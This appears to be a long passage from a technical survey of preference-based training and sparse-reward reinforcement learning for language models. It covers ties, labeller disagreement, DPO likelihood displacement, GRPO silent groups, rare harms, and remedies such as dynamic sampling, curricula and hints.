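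*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that larger differences in quality produce more one-sided choices, so standard training on choices picks up some information about the strength of a preference. This works for differences that labellers sometimes miss, but it cannot separate the spelling mistake from the medical one if both corrections always win. Whitfill and Slocum found that rewards trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than rewards trained on choices. That comparison somewhat favours their method, since only the payment-trained rewards had learned the payment scale.

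### Ties

If a labeller has to choose between two equally good answers, the choice is close to a coin flip, but the loss treats it like any other. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, identifies this forced choice as a source of noise.

Chen and colleagues tested how training on tied pairs affects machine translation. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled the winner. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data made translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy, and summarisation showed the same pattern. The policies also stayed closer to the reference. The formula for the ideal policy predicts this, because when each of two outputs is preferred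 half the time, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them.

Many developers simply discard such pairs. Llama 3's team, for example, kept only those labelled "better" or "significantly better". The alternative is to make a tie a third possible outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, a labeller declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha),$$

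and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If $\alpha = \log 3$, equally good answers tie half the time. A tie label now pulls the gap towards zero: if the model has put two answers 1 apart, a tie gives a push of −0.37. With this change to DPO, Chen and colleagues could add tied pairs without the loss in performance.

Avoiding a loss is a modest benefit, and Lee leaves ties out of the main analysis because a tie never shows which answer is better. The ties in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from automatic scores rather than from people, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human-labelled ties as its main limitation. Lee did find that human ties are concentrated in comparisons between closely matched models, as would be expected if people can't perceive differences below some threshold.

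### Qualities that few pairs test

A large dataset may contain few comparisons that test a particular quality. Suppose that in only 1% of pairs, the two answers differ in how honestly they admit uncertainty, and that labellers favour the more honest answer in 60% of those pairs. By Lee's formula, reliably detecting this preference takes 263 informative labels, which means labelling about 26,300 randomly chosen pairs.

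*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety experiment meant to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers sampled two answers to each request and marked refusals as preferable to compliance. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose the preferred one. Those pairs contained no information about whether to refuse, which was the only thing the dataset was meant to teach.

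One remedy is to choose pairs that test the quality. Lee analyses a two-stage version that uses a small share of the labels to sample every type of prompt, then collects the rest from the types where preferences were clearest. Lee proves that this helps when the differences are concentrated in a few types. When they are spread evenly, as in most of the comparisons on Chatbot Arena, no allocation does substantially better than labelling each type in proportion to how often it occurs. The proof concerns deciding which of two models people prefer, so it applies to reward-model training only by analogy. The method also cannot find a quality that is absent from the first sample.

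### Disagreement between people

A share of 52% can arise in two ways. Everyone may be nearly indifferent, or 52.5% of people may prefer A nine times out of ten while the other 47.5% prefer B just as strongly. The average is 52% in both cases, so a single Bradley–Terry model learns the same gap of 0.08. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the usual interpretation is that each labeller is drawn at random from the population and differences between labellers are random bias. Under this interpretation, settled disagreement can't be distinguished from noise.

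Optimisation makes this worse for the smaller group. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, the reward gap is 0.85. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A by about 23 million, so the 30% almost never get B.

Averages can hide much disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked the six models identically. The rankings matched in large part because there were so few models. The same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86.

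Developers could instead fit a separate reward model to each group. In the evenly split population example, this would recover gaps of about +2.2 and −2.2 instead of the single gap of 0.08. It requires data showing who made each choice, and *Whose Gold?* notes that few datasets keep each annotator's labels. PRISM, a dataset built around individual participants, assigns each conversation to one person, so no two people judge the same item. Developers would also have to decide which group's reward model to use for a user whose group they don't know.

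Letting users state what they want avoids that decision. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one policy that takes a set of weights in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary shifts the weights towards the combinations on which the policy performs worst. The method achieved the best range of trade-offs on most of their tasks. It helps a minority only when they disagree with the majority about how to weigh objectives that already have a reward.

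### Nearly identical answers under DPO

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probability ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −50, and training takes the preferred answer to −52 and the rejected one to −60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the predicted probability of the recorded choice rises from 50% to 69%, but the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement.

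A drop in the preferred answer's probability is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good. Razin and colleagues tested where it goes by training models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never".

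The cause is how a language model scores words. It represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and each possible next word as a vector $W$, and a word's score is the product $W \cdot h$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. As a simplified example, suppose the vectors have two dimensions, the first for agreement and the second for mildness, and let Yes be (1, 0), No be (−1, 0) and Never be (−1.2, −1). Subtracting Never from No gives (0.2, 1). The refusal that both words share cancels out, which leaves a small component towards agreement. Moving $h$ by this difference therefore lowers the score of Never by 1.24 and the score of No by 0.2, but raises the score of Yes by 0.2.

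For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the vectors that the model produces along the preferred and rejected answers. In groups of 512 pairs, a higher score consistently went with a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the fall, so the problem is similarity inside the model rather than shared wording.

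On the dataset of unsafe requests, the effect made models refuse less often, although the training was meant to make them refuse more. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, tended to have high similarity scores. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and increased refusals more than adding an imitation loss on the preferred answers did.

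Pairs of answers that are similar in quality also cause trouble, even when their content differs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a dataset into three parts by the gap between AI-assigned ratings and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Smaller gaps gave worse results. They then trained with DPO on most of the data and finished by training the model to imitate the preferred answers in the closest pairs, about a tenth of the total. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged benchmark, from 9.4% to 14.4%. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, the same model scored 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for plain DPO. Using imitation for a quarter of the data lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result to 6.5%. Close pairs can therefore still be useful, but the evidence for this treatment is mixed.

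### Normalised rewards

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace the falling probabilities to the cancelled term $\beta \log Z$. With that term gone, nothing in the loss keeps the two answers' total probability from shrinking, and whatever they lose goes to answers that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain only a preference for B over A. The policy can satisfy this by moving probability from A to B, but DPO may also lower both and raise C. Im and colleagues discourage this with a penalty:

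$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bar marks a length-normalised probability, $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, which is a per-token average and so doesn't shrink as answers get longer. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is zero when the sum for the two answers equals its starting value.

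Adding the penalty to DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.7% to 25.0%. Across seven tests of general knowledge and reasoning, DPO alone had lowered the average by 3.3 points, and DPO with the penalty raised it by 3.0. Two other models also improved on both measures. Results were less consistent for SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model. The penalty slightly lowered SimPO's win rate on two of the three models. On the third, it raised the win rate but lowered the general test average by 4.1 points.

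Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in probability. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, while the token that fell most in an answer typically lost about 10. This would explain how DPO can improve a model's writing even as its preferred answers become less likely. They did not test whether the penalty protects refusals. It is also reasonable to be cautious about new variants, because *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a study by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for the number of comparisons.

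### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report results in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that seem to weaken the case for discarding close or mediocre pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter model was only about as capable as the model being trained, but the trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks still rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which drew on much stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements, gave 63.0.

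The larger model's answer always counted as preferred, and no one judged the individual pairs. GPT-4o agreed with these labels 80.5% of the time. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's own choices gave a score of 62.9, so the errors in the original labels did little harm.

A simpler experiment shows why training on weak answers can work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81.1. When both answers had three, DPO hardly changed the number. In the three-versus-two pairs, the preferred answer always had one more heading, and this small but consistent difference led the model to write far more headings than either answer contained.

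Geng and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Training towards one weak teacher and away from a weaker one moves the student along the difference between the teachers. That difference points partly towards the truth whenever the first teacher is more accurate. The student improves if this useful part outweighs any overlap between the teachers' errors and its own, as it usually does when the model has many dimensions.

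These experiments show that training can work when both answers are weak, but they don't show that it can work when the gap between them is tiny. In tests with 21 combinations of models, performance rose with the average gap in quality up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two combinations made the model worse. Both paired preferred answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from a smaller one, which had 32 billion parameters in one case and 14 billion in the other. The probabilities of both answers fell during these runs. Geng and colleagues suggest that this was especially harmful because both answers were much better than the model's own, so training made good behaviour less likely.

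## Rare successes and rare harms

A reward is sparse when nearly all of the policy's attempts earn the same amount, so very few of them show which behaviour is better. With a pass-or-fail check, every answer the policy samples may fail, whereas a preference comparison always has a winner, even when both answers are weak.

If a lock opens only after $H$ correct choices between left and right, random guessing opens it with probability $2^{-H}$, which is one in 1,024 for ten choices and about one in a million for twenty. Someone who gets nineteen of the twenty right learns no more than someone who gets them all wrong. If the lock instead showed the number of correct choices at the end of each attempt, the reward would arrive just as late, but nearly every attempt would provide information, so the reward would be delayed but not sparse. The size of a reward is also separate from its sparsity,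 since raising the reward for opening the lock from 1 to 100 doesn't make random guessing open it more often.

Frequent rewards can also be uninformative. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it receives a reward of −1 at every time step until it reaches the top. Before its first success, all attempts of the same length have the same total reward.

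The best-known case of rare success is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, swing past a drop, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network reached human level on many other Atari games but scored zero on this one.

### The chance of a silent group

A language model rarely starts from random behaviour, so what matters is its pass rate $p$ on a prompt, not the number of possible answers. GRPO learns from a pass-or-fail reward only when a group contains both passes and failures. If the $G$ answers in a group are independent, they all pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a silent group is the sum:

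$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a pass rate of 0.05, a group of eight answers has a 66% chance of being silent, meaning that all eight get the same reward. At a pass rate of 0.01, the chance is 92%. Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that most groups of eight are silent once the pass rate drops below 0.083. The formula is symmetric in passes and failures, so a prompt the policy solves 95% of the time produces as many silent groups as one it solves 5% of the time.

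Larger groups are silent less often. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive how large a group needs to be. They start from the average GRPO update on a prompt when the group is very large, and calculate what fraction of it a smaller group achieves. Their formula gives these values:

| Pass rate | Silent groups, 8 answers | Fraction of the large-group update, 8 answers | Answers needed for 95% |
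|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 93% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 90% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 70% | 36 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 54% | 69 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 26% | about 340 |

At a pass rate of 0.05, only 34% of groups are mixed, but the average update is still 54% of its large-group size. The strength of a GRPO update depends on the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as a later section explains. One pass among eight answers gives a standard deviation of 0.33, whereas a very large group would give 0.22. The mixed groups therefore produce updates that are too large, which partly makes up for the groups that produce none.

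The calculation assumes a policy with one weight per prompt. It gives the average update from a single group, not the best way to divide a fixed number of answers into groups. For very rare successes, group size hardly matters. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* that the chance of a mixed group is then about $Gp$, so doubling the group size doubles both the chance of a success and the number of answers generated. A prompt with a pass rate of one in 10,000 takes about 10,000 answers per success, whether in groups of 8 or 64.

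### Measured shares

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 tries. The formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight would give no training signal, and 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded answers gave 43%, so the formula fits well.

In 64 tries at each Big-Math problem, Llama never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved another 7.2%. Bay and Yearick count this 11.2% as giving no training signal at any group size, but 64 tries are too few to show that. A model with a true pass rate of 1% on a problem would fail all 64 tries 53% of the time. The figures also describe a fixed model rather than one in training.

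*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with eight answers per group. All rewards within the group were identical in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or 58.8%. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% towards the end.

A rising share of silent groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, can be a sign of success. As a policy masters a fixed set of prompts, groups that are all correct replace mixed ones. With eight answers per group, a prompt's chance of a silent group rises from under 1% to 66% as its pass rate goes from 0.5 to 0.95. Improvement on hard prompts has the opposite effect, and the chance falls from 92% to 43% as the pass rate goes from 0.01 to 0.1.

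In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. The share of training weight on problems where at least seven of eight answers passed rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. In *Composition-RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base eventually solved about 75% of its MATH training prompts on every attempt, which left roughly 3,000 of 12,000 prompts to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of silent groups from the first step, since learning can stop while other measurements still look normal.

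The share of silent groups also rises when a policy gets worse. Aphale and Liu used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B that had first imitated example solutions for different numbers of epochs. The version with 5.8 epochs of imitation started with a higher pass rate than the version with one epoch (0.187 against 0.151), but in one run its pass rate on test problems fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200. At a pass rate of 0.020, 85% of groups of eight are silent. At its best, the 5.8-epoch version solved 48% of problems at least once in ten tries, compared with 81% for the one-epoch version.

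Aphale and Liu attribute the collapse to silent groups, in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. These groups can explain why the policy struggled to recover, but not why its pass rate fell, because they don't push the policy in any direction. Logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately would distinguish this kind of failure from mastery.

### Do unsolved prompts teach nothing?

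Silent groups are the basis of an argument that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model to solve anything new:

1. Rewards change the policy only through the advantages.
2. If every answer in a group fails, every advantage is zero.
3. If the policy cannot solve a prompt, every group for that prompt fails.
4. The policy can learn to solve a prompt only from updates on that prompt.

These four premises imply that an unsolved prompt stays unsolved, and that training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. However, three of the premises need qualification.

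When every answer in a group is wrong, the advantages are all zero only because GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline. Chen and colleagues scored wrong answers −1 and used no group baseline, so an all-wrong group made the policy less likely to repeat those answers. They trained a model this way on only problems with no pass in eight tries. Given 256 tries per problem, the trained model solved more problems at least once than the original model did on two benchmarks.

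This push contains little information about what would work. On average it points towards a higher pass rate, but its average size is proportional to the current pass rate, so sampling noise overwhelms that average when the pass rate is near zero.

The claim that every group fails depends on what "cannot solve" means, which in practice is that the policy failed every sampled attempt. Sixty-four failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a pass rate as high as 4.6%. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined 218 hard prompts that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. A later test with 128 attempts per prompt produced at least one correct answer for 116 of the 218.

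Image generation gives a similar result. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 20 prompts that its base model had failed 128 times each. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of the 20.

Liao and colleagues found that a whole GRPO run never produced a correct answer for 40.2% of training prompts with Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% with Qwen3-4B. Their runs visited each prompt only about four times, with four or eight answers per visit, so the models may have had a small chance of solving many of these prompts.

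The last premise leaves out that all prompts train the same weights. A technique the policy learns on one problem can raise its pass rate on another where it has never received a reward.

### Jumps from never solved to solved

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, found that hard prompts stayed unsolved for many steps and then abruptly became solved, which seems to refute the argument. A prompt counted as solved if at least one of 64 answers was correct. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 1,024 prompts for ten steps, with eight answers per prompt at each step. They then replayed training twice from the step where the most prompts went from unsolved to solved, changing only the random sampling.

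In one replay, an average of 120 training prompts went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other replay, the averages were 118 and 103. Testing an unchanged model twice would also produce similar numbers of changes in both directions. A prompt with a 1% pass rate has a 47% chance of at least one pass in 64 tries, so two tests of the same model disagree half the time on whether the prompt is solved.

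Chakma and colleagues measured this effect by testing one model twice and comparing which prompts counted as hard each time. The two sets of hard prompts differed about 81% as much as sets from separately trained models did. Real learning and forgetting could also balance out, so Zhu and colleagues may have seen some genuine jumps, but the counts alone don't show how many.

Labelling a problem only as solved or unsolved makes gradual progress look abrupt. Even if the pass rate climbs steadily from 0.1% to 3%, the first correct answer appears at a single training step. If it is the only correct answer in a group of eight, it gets a standardised advantage of +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each failure, so progress can speed up once it has begun.

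Zhu and colleagues also looked for early signs of a jump. The policy was more uncertain near the start of failed answers to prompts it soon solved than near the start of other failed answers. In a test on coding problems, a score based on this difference ranked a prompt that was soon solved above one that stayed unsolved in about 61% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompts with a small existing pass rate might show the same pattern.

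Longer runs provide better evidence that models learn to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, including problems from a benchmark outside the training data. However, a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

The clearest test of how much other prompts contribute is Zhu and Han's *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026). In a training set of 2,000 problems, Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 in all 64 tries. Zhu and Han then trained the model on the full set with ordinary GRPO. The chance of solving one of these 147 problems at least once in eight tries rose from 2.2% to about 24% within 400 steps and then levelled off. After 1,200 steps, more than three quarters of these problems still had no correct answer in the tests.

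Those 147 problems were part of the training set, and the run sampled roughly 600 answers to each. Even at the starting pass rate, the model would solve each problem once or twice on average, so rewards from these problems could explain some of the improvement. But Zhu and Han also tracked 22 problems that the model had failed 64 times and never trained on. Training on other prompts alone raised its average pass rate on these from 0.6% to 23.9%. That gain was at least as large as the gain on the training problems, although 22 problems are a small sample.

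Rewards on hard prompts can still help a model solve other problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, divided MATH problems by difficulty and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each part. The copy trained on the hardest problems barely improved on them, but as training went on it solved more of the test problems that the base model had never solved.

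On OlympiadBench, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 tries rose from 68.8% to 69.9% after training on hard problems alone and fell to 67.9% after training on the full dataset. On another benchmark, both kinds of training lowered the result, though training on hard problems lowered it less. Longer training on hard problems made the model worse at easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues had removed problems that the model still couldn't solve after an initial training run, so the hard problems that remained were ones it could learn to solve.

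Results were worse with harder prompts. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 prompts that had never yielded a correct answer in earlier training, sampling 32 answers per prompt. Accuracy rose slightly and then fell. They attribute the decline to overfitting on the few prompts that did yield a correct answer.

Chakma and colleagues studied an intermediate case, prompts that an earlier study had called unlearnable because performance on them improved little despite occasional successes. In their own runs, performance on these prompts improved about a third as fast as on those labelled learnable. A policy therefore learns little from a prompt with a pass rate near zero alone, and much of its progress on that prompt can come from training on prompts it already solves some of the time.

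### Rare harms

Training can also aim to remove a behaviour that is already rare. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous drug dose in one answer out of 10,000, and each training step samples 8,000 answers. A step then contains 0.8 such answers on average. The chance that it contains none is $(1-0.0001)^{8000} \approx 0.45$, and in those steps there is no dangerous recommendation for the reward to penalise.

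Rare harms have little effect on the average reward. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and scores one point less than an ordinary answer, eliminating the behaviour raises the average by 0.0001. If the rewards of ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 8,000 answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0022, which is 22 times that gain. A policy could also keep the harmful behaviour and reach the same average by scoring 0.0001 higher on all its other answers.

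*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette, 2026) points out that two policies can have the same average reward but very different chances of producing an exceptional answer. The same is true of rare low rewards. A harsher penalty would make a rare harm count for more in the average, but it wouldn't make examples of it appear more often. Most training steps would still have one example or none, and a step with one would make a much larger update.

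Missing examples of harm are also harder to notice than missing successes. When a policy fails every attempt at a mathematics problem, the attempts all get the same reward and provide no training signal, which can be logged. When a group of medical answers contains no dangerous one, the answers still differ in clarity and completeness, so their rewards differ and training proceeds normally. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) likewise notes that ordinary sampling provides very little signal about low-reward outputs.

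The largest difference from rare success is what happens after training finds an example. Reinforcing a success makes the next success more likely, whereas correcting a harm makes the next example rarer. The one-weight policy from the first section shows the effect. If $q$ is the probability of the rare behaviour, exact policy-gradient training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \pm\, c\,q^2(1-q)^2,$$

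with a plus sign if the behaviour is a success and a minus sign if it is a harm. The constant $c$ depends on the learning rate and the reward gap. One factor of $q(1-q)$ comes from the size of the gradient, and the other from how much the probability moves when the weight does.

While $q$ is small, $1/q$ changes by a constant amount per step. Suppose a harm starts at one in 10,000 and training needs 1,000 steps to halve its frequency. The next two halvings take 2,000 and 4,000 steps. The frequency of a success that starts equally rare doubles in 500 steps, then in 250, then in 125. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't remove this asymmetry, because the average update still shrinks in proportion to $q$ as examples become rarer.

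Training can reinforce a correct answer even if the policy has solved the problem only once, but a policy that avoids a harm 9,999 times in 10,000 may still be unacceptable. At ten million answers a day, it would give 1,000 harmful ones. Progress also becomes harder to measure as the harm gets rarer. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no harmful ones, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

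This assumes that the harm is spread evenly over prompts, which is often unrealistic. A model could have the same overall rate of one in 10,000 if only one prompt in 1,000 elicited dangerous answers, and did so 10% of the time. A group of eight answers to such a prompt would include at least one dangerous answer 57% of the time, so training could correct the behaviour fairly easily if the training set contained prompts of that kind.

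## Ways to learn from rare events

Developers can help a policy learn more from rare successes by changing which prompts they train it on, what it samples for each prompt, or how they score the results. They need other methods for rare harms, because harmful examples become scarcer as training succeeds.

### Discarding silent groups

The simplest change is to discard prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, and sample more prompts until the batch is full. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with 16 answers per prompt, and dynamic sampling raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. They had already added four other changes to GRPO, including a wider limit for update clipping, so the gain may partly depend on those.

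Dynamic sampling requires generating extra answers. If 60% of groups provide no learning signal, filling a batch takes 2.5 times as many answers. *DAPO* reports that training time hardly changed, because the run needed fewer steps. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger increase on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Dynamic sampling generated 1.26 million answers, compared with 573,000 for GRPO, and took 10.4 hours instead of 6.8. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose only from 37.0 to 38.0. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with groups of eight required more computation without improving accuracy.

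Dynamic sampling also does little for the hardest prompts, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out. With groups of eight answers, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 is kept about 13 times as often as one with a pass rate of 0.01. Ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance, because groups whose answers all get the same reward add nothing to its updates. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of answers per prompt, so a hard prompt can get enough attempts to produce a success, though this requires many samples when successes are very rare.

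### Predicting which prompts will be useful

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to predict which prompts will give mixed groups before generating any answers. The prediction can be based on each prompt's own record, but relying on that record can make the selection too narrow. Liang and colleagues found that one existing method, DPS, kept choosing from a small set of prompts that had worked before. Another, MoPPS, covered more of the dataset but chose more prompts that didn't give mixed groups early in training.

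Their own method splits each batch between two kinds of prompt. The first kind gave a mixed group last time, and the method favours those with pass rates near one half. The second kind is either untried or gave a silent group last time. The method estimates pass rates for these from results on prompts with similar internal representations in the model. It adjusts the split to keep the share of mixed groups near a target such as 90%.

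With the same number of answers as GRPO, this raised the average score from 37.0 to 39.2 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.2 to 47.5 on a 7-billion-parameter one. Dynamic sampling reached 38.0 and 45.6 with more than twice as many answers. Choosing the prompts took about two seconds per step. Methods of this kind cannot help with a prompt that the policy never solves, because they only decide how to divide the attempts among prompts.

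### Adding easier prompts

A curriculum adds easier tasks in the hope that what the policy learns on them will help with harder ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle in which the model receives a star-shaped network as a list of connections and has to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the puzzle with ten branches of ten nodes each, and its success rate stayed at zero under ordinary training.

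Replacing half the training set with networks of five branches of five nodes solved the problem, with no change to the algorithm or the reward. Other easy networks didn't help. When the networks had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then guess. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so developers may not need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

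Mathematics problems gave the opposite result. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. After training on these alone, the model solved 32.9% of them within 16 tries. Adding 256 easier problems lowered this to 23.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered the success rate of single attempts from 13.6% to 2.2%. The easier problems did improve scores on AIME 2025.

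Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, in which progress on problems the policy already solves holds back progress on the rest. For the one-weight policy from the first section, the expected gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at a pass rate of 30% and 0.005 at 0.5%, so the easier problem's gradient is about 42 times as large on any weights the two problems share. Easy problems also take up space in each batch, which may explain part of the drop.

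The two results are compatible if the effect of easy tasks depends on whether they need the same procedure as the hard ones. Searching ten branches uses the same method as searching five, but two competition problems may have nothing in common. In a test with one hard and one easy problem, Qu and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a related one.

### Reusing prompts that are always solved

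As a policy improves, more prompts produce groups in which every answer is correct. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, each only on problems it had solved in all eight tries. In their most effective method, they prompted the policy to write two deliberately wrong solutions and grouped these with six correct ones. The standardised advantages are then +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one.

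This method averaged 31.5 over eight benchmarks on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 41.2 on the 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 28.9 and 38.7 for GRPO. Adding imaginary zero rewards to the group, which makes every correct answer's advantage positive, did worse than GRPO on the larger model, so the content of the wrong answers seems to matter. But errors written on request may differ from the policy's natural ones, so some of the training could go toward suppressing mistakes that the policy would rarely make.

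### Hints during training

Choosing other prompts doesn't make a hard prompt easier, but a hint can. The case for training with hints has three steps:

1. With a hint, the policy solves a hard prompt some of the time, so its groups contain both successes and failures.
2. Mixed groups produce a gradient.
3. That gradient also improves the policy when the hint is absent.

The first two hold whenever the hint lets some answers pass but not all. The third is less certain, because a student who practises finishing proofs from a given first line may never learn to find that line.

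Qu and colleagues tested the third step on their 256 hard problems. They gave the model the opening of a human-written solution, usually the shortest opening that had let it succeed at least once, and asked it to continue. Half of the training prompts included this help. After training, the model solved 42.5% of the problems within 16 tries without help, compared with 32.9% after ordinary training. On HMMT 2025, a separate competition, its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 37.8%.

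Learning with hints carries over, but most of the improvement on the hard problems came from ordinary training. The untrained model solved 7.4% of them within 16 tries in a fresh test, so some had a small pass rate despite the 128 failures. Hints helped more when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems, with single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems at 14.0% with hints and 2.2% without.

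Qu and colleagues attribute the carry-over to backtracking. After reading a partial solution, a reasoning model often restates or rechecks earlier steps, so it practises from points it could also reach without help. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as their explanation predicts.

Training the model to imitate the full human solutions worked much worse than using them as a starting point for its own attempts. After this training, the model solved 12.4% of the hard problems within 16 tries, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%.

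### How much a success depends on its hint

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure whether a hinted success is likely to help without the hint. For a correct answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with hint $h$, they define hint reliance as

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,h) - \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

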